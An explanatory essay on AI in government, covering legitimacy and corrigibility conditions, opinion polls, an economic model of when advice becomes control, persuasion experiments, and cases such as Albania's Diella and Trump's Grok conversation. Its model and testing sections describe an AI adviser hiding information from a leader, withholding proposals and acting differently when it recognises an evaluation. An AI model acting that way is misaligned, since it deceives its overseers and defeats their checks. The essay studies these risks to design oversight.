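Rost combines these objections with several others in a test for any proposal to give an AI a role in government. He applies it to an arrangement much more cautious than an AI dictatorship. In this arrangement, a single system, far more capable than any human institution at much of the work of government, has one defined job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National, regional and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or end the AI's role, and must regularly decide whether to renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

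An arrangement must meet all six conditions to pass. Rost first tests each one on an existing institution where the experts know more than their overseers, but not overwhelmingly more.

| Condition | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligent authority | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess its reasons | Wisconsin judges may consult a secret risk score but not let it determine a sentence | Citizens cannot follow its reasoning | Structural, needs new theory |
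| Accountability: it is open, answers to overseers and faces sanctions | Central bankers publish minutes, testify and can lose their posts | Overseers cannot judge its answers | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days | It must accept limits it could overcome | Depends on technical progress |
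| Non-domination: people can contest and constrain it | Governments, parliament and courts check the European Commission | Its advantage over people gives it uncontrolled power | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments can object to draft European laws | Its success keeps justifying a wider role | Structural, better design may help |
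| Resilience: government can survive its failure | Regulators added overlapping safeguards after the 2008 financial crisis | Too much depends on one system | Structural, better design may help |

Rost calls four of the failures structural because they come from the gap in ability and would appear in any version of the arrangement. Constitutional designers already know how to approach two of them. One is that the AI's role could grow. For example, legislatures might give it new subjects because it did so well on the old one, or it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and receive approval afterwards. Written limits enforced by an independent body could slow this. The other is dependence on one system, and the obvious remedy is to use several with different objectives.

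Rost argues that better design can't fix the other two, because the gap in ability causes them. A legislature that finds its central bank too powerful can rewrite the bank's mandate or change its governors. But no amendment would enable citizens to follow reasoning beyond human understanding, or to contest the decisions of an AI that outperforms them at every step of the dispute. Removing the gap would also remove the reason for having the AI. According to Rost, political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and philosophers would need new accounts of justification and control for a case where they don't.

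The conditions also tend to fail together. A central bank can explain itself badly and still face a legislature that asks hard questions and can replace its governors, so one working check makes up for a weak one. But people can understand a superintelligent authority's reasons, judge its answers and contest its decisions only if they can evaluate what it does. Once they can't, all three checks weaken together.

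Rost takes his conditions largely from democratic and republican theory, so an unelected superintelligence unsurprisingly fails them. He argues that the test isn't rigged, because it gives varied results for existing institutions. That is fair, but he also admits that no existing institution fully meets all six conditions. Failing one of them therefore can't by itself show that an arrangement is worse than what countries already have.

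Rost's claim about incomprehensibility is more doubtful. He expects a superintelligent system's reasoning to be beyond human understanding because its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people can't. But answers are often much easier to check than to find. Someone who could never work out the factors of a very large number can confirm them by multiplying. Similarly, an AI might discover a pension reform that no economist had thought of but that any economist could understand. Rost accepts that the legitimacy problem would become a technical one if better tools could make the AI's reasoning accessible. The non-domination problem would remain, because people could still be unable to stop a ruler they understood.

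### Whether people would accept it

Estlund's argument shows only that knowledge alone does not give an AI a right to rule, so an AI might still acquire that right another way, such as by winning a vote. Lechterman reports that in a 2021 poll by his university, most Europeans wanted AI to replace at least some of their politicians. More recent surveys give very different impressions.

Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how large a role AI should play in governing, and YouGov (2026) asked how well it writes laws. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) reports a poll of young American voters conducted with the website StoppingSocialism.com. The Spectator's *Half of voters prefer AI to Keir Starmer* (2025) covers a British poll by Merlin Strategy. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which studies public participation in decisions about AI, surveyed people in 69 countries in the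 ninth round of its Global Dialogues.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2,505 US adults, June 2025 | How much of a role should AI play in "making decisions about how to govern the country"? | Big 4%, small 23%, none 60%, not sure 13% |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters under 40, 31 October to 2 November 2025 | Would you support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy decisions? | Support 41%, oppose 49%, not sure 10% |
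| The Spectator | 2,000 UK adults, published 5 November 2025 | "Who do you think would do a better job of running the country?" | Keir Starmer 51%, AI 49% |
| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, 31 March to 2 April 2026, each asked about 15 of 22 tasks | How capable is AI now at writing legislation, compared with professionals? | Better 12%, equal 16%, worse 47%, not sure 25% |
| CIP | 1,103 people in 69 countries | How would you most like community decisions handled? | AI helps me understand while I decide 49.7%, a human decides for me 8.4%, AI decides for me 3.7% |

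Much of the variation comes from the questions. Rasmussen Reports told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians, and asked them to suppose that AI continued to improve. Even so, more opposed the idea than supported it, and 56 per cent opposed letting an AI determine people's constitutional rights. The British poll offered a choice between AI and one particular prime minister, Keir Starmer. Among supporters of the opposition party Reform UK, 70 per cent wanted him replaced, probably more because of their views on Starmer than their views on AI.

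Pew's question is the most useful for judging acceptance, because its wording is neutral and it concerns what AI should do, not how well it would do it. Its respondents objected to AI taking part in government decisions but were not hostile to AI in general. Only 12 per cent wanted it to have no role in forecasting the weather, and 15 per cent no role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. YouGov's question concerns competence, and people who thought AI wrote better laws might still not want it to pass them.

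CIP's figures on trust need particular care. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Its *Democracy and AI* gives the same percentage for a different claim, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local representatives. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 37 per cent think AI could decide better than their government. People may also trust a chatbot more than a politician while trusting neither very much.

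The ninth round of the dialogues comes closest to testing Estlund's distinction between being good at deciding and having the right to decide. About 37 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, but fewer than 4 per cent named an AI as their first choice to make community decisions for them. When CIP asked them to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans, 66 per cent still said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. Many participants evidently saw the difference Estlund describes. Support was somewhat higher for Hidalgo's delegates: 27 per cent would let an AI represent their arguments, though fewer than 10 per cent would send one to a meeting in their place. CIP recruited its participants online, two thirds of them were under 35, and it does not claim that they represent their countries.

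Even if opinion changed and a large majority told pollsters that they wanted an AI government, that would not authorise one, because people who answer a question about a hypothetical system have not agreed to obey a real one. A referendum on a particular system, after a campaign in which its opponents could speak freely, would carry much more weight. It would give the AI a claim to rule that did not rest on its intelligence, which would partly answer Estlund.

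Consenting once to AI rule would not answer Pettit, since a man who sells himself into slavery still has a master. The majority also could not consent on behalf of people who voted against the system or were too young to vote. Consent would have to be renewable. If the AI served for four years, faced rival candidates and kept in place officials who could run the country without it, voters could remove it and it would be their agent, much as a prime minister is. To judge well whether to re-elect it, they would need information about its record from a source it did not control.

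## When advice becomes control

Altman's president can legally reject any of ChatGPT-7's advice. People who expect AI to remain an instrument of government conclude that she still decides, but those who expect leaders to become figureheads reply that this right matters little if she never has a good reason to use it.

Someone who always follows advice may or may not still be in control. A patient who has never refused her surgeon's advice has still chosen each operation, but a company chairman who signs whatever his managers send him probably isn't running the company. Economists have worked out when a person in charge will stop questioning an adviser, and researchers have tested how officials and the public respond to advice from machines.

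### Why a sensible leader stops checking

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the same as nominal authority, from real authority, or "effective control over decisions". In their model a boss can always overrule her subordinate but often has good reason not to. Applied to a leader and an adviser, it works as follows:

1. The leader and the adviser separately investigate several policies that look alike at first, some of which would do serious harm. The leader learns which policy is best for her with probability *E*, and the adviser learns what each policy would do with probability *e*.
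2. If the leader learns the answer, she chooses her best policy whatever the adviser recommends.
3. If only the adviser learns the answer, it recommends the policy it prefers. The leader approves, because this policy will suit her with probability *a* and choosing blindly could be disastrous.
4. If neither learns the answer, nothing happens.

The adviser has real authority in the third case, which arises in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of decisions.

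Suppose the right policy is worth 1 to the leader and one that doesn't suit her is worth nothing. Investigation takes up her time, and each further improvement in her chance of success costs more than the last, so let the total cost be *E*²/2. Her expected payoff is then:

*E + (1 − E)ea − E²/2*

A leader who fails to find the answer can still expect to gain *ae* by approving the adviser's recommendation, so finding the answer herself is worth only 1 − *ae* more. She should investigate until the marginal cost of effort, *E*, equals that gain, which makes her best effort *E* = 1 − *ae*. She should therefore investigate less when the adviser is more capable or its preferences suit her better.

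Suppose a human adviser finds the answer half the time and his preferences suit the leader nine times in ten. The leader does best with an effort of 0.55, which leaves the adviser deciding 22.5 per cent of cases and gives her a payoff of about 0.60. If an AI with the same preferences replaces him and always finds the answer, her best level of effort falls to 0.10, the AI decides 90 per cent of cases, and her payoff rises to 0.905.

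The leader has given up most of her real authority and is about 50 per cent better off. Nobody deceived her, and she would be worse off if she took that authority back. Urging leaders to check AI more carefully may therefore achieve little, because a leader in this position has good reasons to check less.

Overload and urgency both give advisers more control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that urgency makes her more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look. A government that used AI to consider ten times as many proposals and respond to events in minutes would subject its leader to both pressures.

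### Trusting the wrong adviser

These gains depend on the leader knowing how well the AI's preferences suit her. Suppose she believes they suit her 90 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50 per cent. She checks as little as before, and the AI still decides 90 per cent of cases, but half of those decisions don't suit her.

| Adviser | Chance it finds the answer (*e*) | Chance its choice suits her (*a*): believed / true | Her effort (*E*) | Share the adviser decides | Her payoff |
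|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rightly trusted | 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.601 |
| AI, rightly trusted | 1 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| AI, wrongly trusted | 1 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.545 |
| AI, rightly distrusted | 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Human, wrongly trusted | 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.511 |

Her payoff of 0.545 with the AI is lower than the 0.601 she got from the less capable human, provided his preferences really did suit her nine times in ten. The AI is the worse choice only because she misjudged its preferences. If she had known them, she would have checked it more and got 0.625. If she had misjudged the human as badly, she would have got only 0.511 from him, less than she got with the AI.

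The loss from wrongly trusting an adviser grows with the adviser's ability, quadrupling when that ability doubles. She loses 0.02 by wrongly trusting the human and 0.08 by wrongly trusting the AI, compared with what she could have got by knowing the adviser's preferences.

She could discover the mistake fairly soon. Even with an effort of 0.10, she finds the best policy on her own in one case out of ten. After two hundred decisions she would have about twenty such cases, and the AI would have recommended a different policy in about ten of them, when she expected two. A little independent checking is valuable, which supports the view that leaders can keep AI as an instrument. But checking works only if she can find the best policy without asking the same AI, and if the AI behaves no better in the cases she is likely to check.

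### What the model leaves out

The example holds the adviser's ability fixed, whereas Aghion and Tirole let the adviser choose how hard to work. An adviser who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so the boss may gain by leaving him alone. They find that a firm does best when its boss is somewhat overloaded, because her subordinates can then count on her not to interfere. A leader can check an AI system's work without discouraging it, so she has one less reason to leave it alone.

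However, an adviser with its own preferences may not want the leader to be well informed. If she knows which policy is best for her, the adviser benefits only if that policy also suits it. If she doesn't know, the adviser gets its preferred policy whenever it has identified one. Aghion and Tirole show that the adviser gains from informing her only if the policy she prefers is more likely to suit it than the adviser is to identify its own preferred policy. An AI that always identified its preferred policy would never gain from informing her, so it would have no reason to make its work easier for her to check. This doesn't apply to an AI that shares her preferences.

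A leader who cannot identify the best policy may still have some control. If one possible policy would be worse for her than doing nothing, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the adviser proves that it isn't that one. A president might not know the best target for a missile strike, for instance, but she could demand proof that the proposed target was not a hospital. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" when the person receiving it can verify it and "soft" when she has to take the adviser's word for it. A leader's control over a highly capable AI would depend partly on how much of its advice came with evidence that someone else could check.

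The model also assumes that the adviser cannot change what the leader wants, and that her own investigation doesn't rely on the adviser. Because the model covers a single round, it doesn't allow for her skills fading after years of checking one case in ten. Her payoff also differs from the public's, since she might be very happy with an AI that was good at getting her re-elected.

The model's most important omission for the question of who governs is why the adviser's choices suit the leader. One AI might work from a president's aims, while another always pursues economic growth, which she happens to favour. Each could make choices that suit her nine times in ten. The two are equivalent in the model, although only the first leaves her with effective authority.

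### Officials who have no reason to learn

A leader who wants an independent check on AI needs people who still study the problems themselves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) extends this kind of model to a principal who can give a decision to either a person or an AI. In the model, the AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the person might learn something useful with enough reason to make the effort.

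Athey, Bryan and Gans find that a principal who needs a person to do his own research is more likely to give him authority over the decision. She may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or adopt one that may be biased. These choices preserve his incentive to do the research. If an official responsible for flood defences knows that an AI will settle nine cases out of ten, he will benefit from his own research only in the tenth. He will probably visit fewer rivers, and in time he will know less about them.

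A minister could avoid this without buying a worse system by reserving some decisions for officials. She would choose decisions that required them to keep learning about the whole field. If the AI were better than the officials, those decisions would be somewhat worse on average, and the public would be worse off. But the minister would have people who could tell her whether the AI was still pursuing her aims. How valuable that is depends on how likely she is to have misjudged the AI.

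### How officials respond to machine advice

The leader in the model relies on her adviser exactly as much as her beliefs justify, but real people may rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, or relying too much, can make someone miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or follow a wrong instruction. People may also reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

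Better machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a highly capable AI were wrong once in a thousand cases, its users might therefore be poor at noticing the error.

Experiments run before chatbots came into wide use did not find that officials simply obey algorithms. The public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, in which participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers attributed the prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. But in the second, they were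 more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever source it was attributed to.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no effect of the teacher's ethnicity. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly through a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought the scandal might have made officials more alert to bias. If so, the result may not last once people forget the scandal.

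*‘Just like I thought’* reports another Dutch experiment, in which police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers could catch some of a system's errors but would seldom use it to correct their own. A leader who used AI this way would keep control of her decisions but lose much of the benefit of the advice.

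Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to military command. In May 2025 they gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Each cadet made an initial identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

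Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helped but say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, and people who choose a military career may differ from others before any training. Identifying a target is also much simpler than deciding whether to start a war, because someone can later confirm what the target was. The study is an encouraging sign that people can learn to use such advice well, but it provides little evidence about how a president would use advice on questions with no agreed answer.

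Legislators, too, would have difficulty checking advice from language models. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasoning of commercial models with the explanatory memoranda that accompany Romanian bills. It uses the term "cascading bounded rationality" for the way failures compound when a legislator with limited time consults a limited model, which is evaluated by people or systems with limits of their own. Suppose a model misses one legal problem in ten, and a legislator and an evaluator would each catch half of what it missed. If their failures were independent, only one problem in forty would get past all three. If the legislator and the evaluator both consulted the same model first, they might miss the same problems it did, and nearly one in ten would get through.

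### How chatbots influence the public

Most of the recent experiments on language models have tested members of the public. The task closest to a politician's work comes from *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), in which Fisher, Feng and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot while forming political opinions and dividing a city's funds among public services. Some chatbots had a liberal slant and others a conservative one. Participants' opinions and budgets shifted towards the chatbot's slant even when it opposed their own politics. Unlike politicians, though, the participants didn't have to answer to voters and had no officials to warn them.

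Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people skilled at persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to.

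The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved people's views 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They still moved views 4.1 points less than AI did.

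AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

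This suggests that, as a simple precaution, a leader could limit how much an AI adviser may write. A minister could check three claims from a one-page memo in a morning, but not 37 claims made in a fifteen-minute conversation. One drawback is that the claims left out might be true and important. Another is that the AI would still be about as persuasive as a very good debater.

AI could change what people did as well as what they said. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to professional canvassers. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence. However, donating part of £1 is a much smaller decision than signing a treaty.

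When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and no effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. A leader who had one persuasive conversation would probably return close to her old view. But she might sign an order the same afternoon. She could also talk to her adviser every day, and nobody has shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

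Advice without an instruction to persuade may have less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ among the three groups. The canvassing experiment may have had a different result because Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise money. In any case, a leader's praise for her AI adviser is poor evidence that the adviser has changed her decisions.

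Flattery is also an unreliable guide to how AI advice will change a person's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty common choice problems. Some had no chatbot, some used an ordinary one, and others used one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot framed its advice in favour of people's initial inclinations, but it made their choices less polarised on average. This could be good if people had learned something that moved them away from a rash choice. But if AI had the same effect on politicians, a socialist and a conservative might both feel that it agreed with them while their budgets grew more alike.

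*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that language models persuade people less well when they are thought to be politically biased. A leader who distrusted her AI would therefore be harder to steer, but this protection would depend on her belief about the system, which might be wrong. She might dismiss an unbiased warning from a system her party disliked and accept a biased forecast from one it had chosen.

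It is uncertain how much of this applies to heads of government. They have aides, rivals and strong opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a somewhat smaller AI advantage among people who knew more about the issue or already agreed with the proposal. But leaders also decide many things they know little about, often in a hurry. The findings on the public show that AI can shift the views of people who are free to disagree, but not that a government's own AI adviser would try to shift its leader's views or that the leader would give way.

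### How to tell who is deciding

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate as one measure of the subordinate's real authority, but they warn that he may withhold proposals he knows the boss would reject. An AI could do the same, so the number of times a president overrules it is no better a guide to its real authority than the number of its recommendations she signs.

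They also suggest looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom people try to influence. If lobbyists stopped inviting a minister to dinner and started writing submissions designed to sway her AI system, they would evidently think the system mattered more than she did. But a leader consulting a chatbot is very little evidence that it controls decisions. For example, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, cited Google's Gemini to rebut criticism of whom he had invited to a cabinet meeting, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

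The best evidence of whether advice has become control would come from changing either the president or the AI adviser while keeping the other the same. For example, two presidents, one who puts cheap fuel first and one who puts clean air first, could each decide the same hundred cases with one AI adviser and then with another.

| What changes | If the president has effective authority | If the adviser controls the president |
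|---|---|---|
| The president's aims | Most decisions that involve those aims change | Decisions stay nearly the same |
| The AI adviser | Decisions stay nearly the same, except where one adviser was mistaken | Decisions change to fit the new adviser's preferences |

To test whether presidents or their AI advisers are making the decisions, we can compare how many decisions change when each is replaced. If replacing the president changed sixty decisions and replacing the adviser changed five, the presidents would be deciding. Elections and changes of AI supplier allow a rough comparison, but the facts also change between one government and the next. A government could keep the facts the same by using past cases, though an AI that recognised the exercise might follow the president's aims more closely than usual. Someone independent of the system would therefore have to design the cases and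 disguise them as real work.

The test would miss an adviser that had changed what the president wanted, because her decisions would still match her wishes. To detect this, she could write down her aims and provisional choice before seeing the advice, much as the West Point cadets made an identification before receiving advice. A change of mind would not be enough to show control, because good advice is meant to change people's minds. A president who drops a dam project after learning that the valley is on a fault line has made a better decision without giving up control of it.

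Whether an AI adviser controls a leader depends on whether bad advice changes her mind as easily as good advice. Officials could test this in an exercise by giving her 100 recommendations, each contrary to her first choice, of which they knew 50 to be sound and 50 to be seriously flawed. If she accepted 45 of the sound ones and five of the flawed ones, she would be using the advice to make her own decisions. If she accepted 45 of each, the adviser could persuade her to do almost anything, even though she had rejected ten recommendations.

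## What governments have handed to AI so far

No government is known to have run such an exercise on its own leader. The evidence about how much authority governments have handed to AI comes from official announcements, journalists' interviews and a few leaks. It is uneven because governments publicise the titles they give to AI but say much less about how officials use it at work.

### Albania's minister without a ministry

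Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the Albanian government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister of state for artificial intelligence. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. He promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". The government did not explain who would supervise the system or how it would stop people from manipulating it.

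Awarding every public contract in a country would be a large transfer of authority, but Rama has also described Diella's job much more modestly. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he says the government is not delegating to Diella the responsibility for governing or making final decisions, but only the work of processing data and answering quickly, which it does better than people.

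The decree on Diella makes Rama responsible for it, but El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* notes that nobody ever named a particular person as legally responsible for its decisions. Both can be true, since a prime minister can answer to parliament for a system while a company that loses a tender still doesn't know whom to sue. The opposition Democratic Party asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and it has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

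Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own. A year after its appointment, it had hardly started work on tenders, and the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in them was still unclear. Reida Kashta, director of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that the people in charge had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

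On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new system in which one central body will help state institutions with their purchasing. According to *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, so companies will no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. Diella's avatar presented the reform in a video message. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

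This is a much smaller job than awarding contracts, but it could have more influence than it seems to. A road builder whose file wrongly listed an unpaid tax bill might lose a contract before any official had compared the bids. If the risk analysis marked ten tenders in a hundred as suspicious, officials would probably examine those ten closely and let the other ninety through. Officials would still make every final decision, as Rama promised, but the system would supply much of their information.

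The people who run the system would then have considerable power too. The state agency AKSHI developed and manages Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI's managers rigged tenders for a criminal group, apparently in return for bribes, and they put its director and her deputy under house arrest. El País Uruguay found no sign that anyone had used Diella for wrongdoing.

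Diella's avatar told critics in parliament that it had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to. That is true of the software, but the people who configure it may have relatives and friends they want to favour. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, told El País that if the system deploying such tools lacks integrity, AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses.

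### A Japanese party with an AI leader

Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, also announced in September 2025 that an AI would lead it. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had stepped down after the party failed to win seats that summer. According to TRT World, the party had no seats in the national legislature and still had to name a human representative for official filings. It named Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researches AI. He said the AI would not dictate members' political activities and would concentrate on matters such as how to divide the party's resources.

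An AI that fully controlled these decisions would govern only a party's budget. This could matter more if the party won elections, because the candidates who got the money would be more likely to enter parliament. For now, the AI has even less public power than Diella, and the law still requires a person to sign for the party.

### Leaders who ask chatbots

Some leaders have consulted AI without giving it any title. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often sought second opinions from ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat. He asked them what others had done about an issue and whether the government should take the completely opposite view. His spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information.

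Kristersson was free to ignore the answers, and nothing in his account suggests that he stopped listening to his officials. Asking for the opposite view may even have increased his control, since it could have brought him options his staff had left out. But the foreign examples he saw also depended on the chatbots. If they mentioned Denmark's policy and left out Portugal's, he would have had no reason to notice the omission.

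The South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, cited Gemini in 2026 to defend invitations to his cabinet meeting that he had already sent. The chatbot had no power over his decision, because he was only using it to win an argument, but he did present an American company's product to the public as a neutral judge. A leader who does this can usually get a favourable answer by choosing how to word the question.

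### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

A more serious case concerns the use of force. Cortellessa (2026) reported in TIME's *What Trump Has Built* that Donald Trump questioned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026), which summarises the report, Trump spent hours asking about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was there said Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later, in January 2026.

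The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. The account of the conversation comes from one anonymous official. The American government was already putting heavy pressure on Venezuela with a naval blockade and a military campaign against drug cartels. Maduro was also widely known to be unpopular, so Trump could have heard the same prediction from almost any adviser.

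The prediction seems to have been right, since Venezuelans celebrated in large numbers after the capture, but that doesn't show that it influenced Trump. Leaders may have already decided by the time they hear an accurate forecast, and they may start a war because of a wrong one.

The conversation could still have mattered. Grok's answer might have reassured a hesitant president, though it covered only whether people would celebrate on the first day, and he also needed to know who would govern the country a month later. Trump chose the question, so he may have been responsible for any gap in the advice. But Musk, whose company can change how Grok answers, was in the room, and none of the president's other advisers could have known what the chatbot would say.

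### The dispute over the president's chats

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They argued that, under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, any questions he or his staff asked chatbots for official work, and the answers, belong to the United States. They also objected that Trump had "consulted Grok—but not Congress" about Venezuela.

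They also asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to MeriTalk, their questions included whether AI companies can keep, read or train models on the White House's conversations, and what stops staff from entering classified information. IBTimes UK reports that the request also covered Trump's use of chatbots in front of people outside the government, such as Musk. That could matter because if Trump talked to Grok on Musk's phone, the only full record might be at Musk's company.

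A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. That statement covers the chats only if the White House thinks the law requires it to keep them. In April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, and the White House then loosened its record-keeping rules. Schiff (2026), writing with other senators, complained that the change let staff choose which records to preserve. If the White House accepted the Justice Department's opinion, it could delete the Grok conversation and still say that it had kept everything the law required.

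Historians have sued to protect the president's papers and electronic messages, and House Democrats' Litigation Task Force filed a supporting brief signed by 106 members. The deadline for the briefing passed, and no reply to the letter appears to have become public by 20 November. That day Raskin released further letters, reported in Boston 25 News' *The Latest*, telling several agencies to preserve messages on apps such as Signal, which can delete them automatically. He will chair the judiciary committee when Democrats take control of Congress in January, and could then subpoena the chatbot records that he could only request in October.

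Raskin and Garcia's letter mentions another incident, in which the chatbot's influence is easier to trace. According to press reports the letter cites, the American military received an intelligence report in 2026 that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

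If these reports are accurate, a chatbot's false statement prompted the armed forces to prepare an interception that could have led to war with China. The officers planning it may not have known that a chatbot was involved. They could still override the chatbot, and did so only because somebody checked where the claim came from. In the Venezuelan case, the president knew he was talking to a machine, and its answer was probably true.

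### AI inside the British government

AI has many more chances to influence decisions through routine work than through a president's occasional conversation with it. Dunn's investigation of Westminster, published in the New Statesman in April 2026, found AI drafting officials' emails, writing speeches for the House of Commons and summarising briefings. One company told him that the government used its products to analyse new education and defence policies.

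The use of a language model to write some of the text of a British act of parliament came to light almost by accident. In April 2025 an official sent colleagues a newspaper story about plans in the United Arab Emirates to have AI write laws. It amused them, because Britain had already done it. One told Dunn that they had been "tempted to say: 'We got there first'", but they decided to keep quiet. Members of parliament therefore did not know to ask how the text had been produced or who had checked it.

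The AI-drafted text may not have changed what the law does. An official who knows what a clause should say can ask a model for a draft and correct it, as she might correct a junior colleague's, and she would still have decided what the law says. But small choices of wording can decide cases. If a model wrote that a council "may" inspect a building where the minister had wanted "must", and nobody noticed, the council could lawfully choose not to inspect it.

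Dunn reports that officials also used AI to analyse departments' bids for the Spending Review of June 2025, which set out the government's spending plans for housing, schools, hospitals and border control. Ministers fought over the review as usual, and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor of the exchequer, presented it. She could have rejected any of the AI's analysis.

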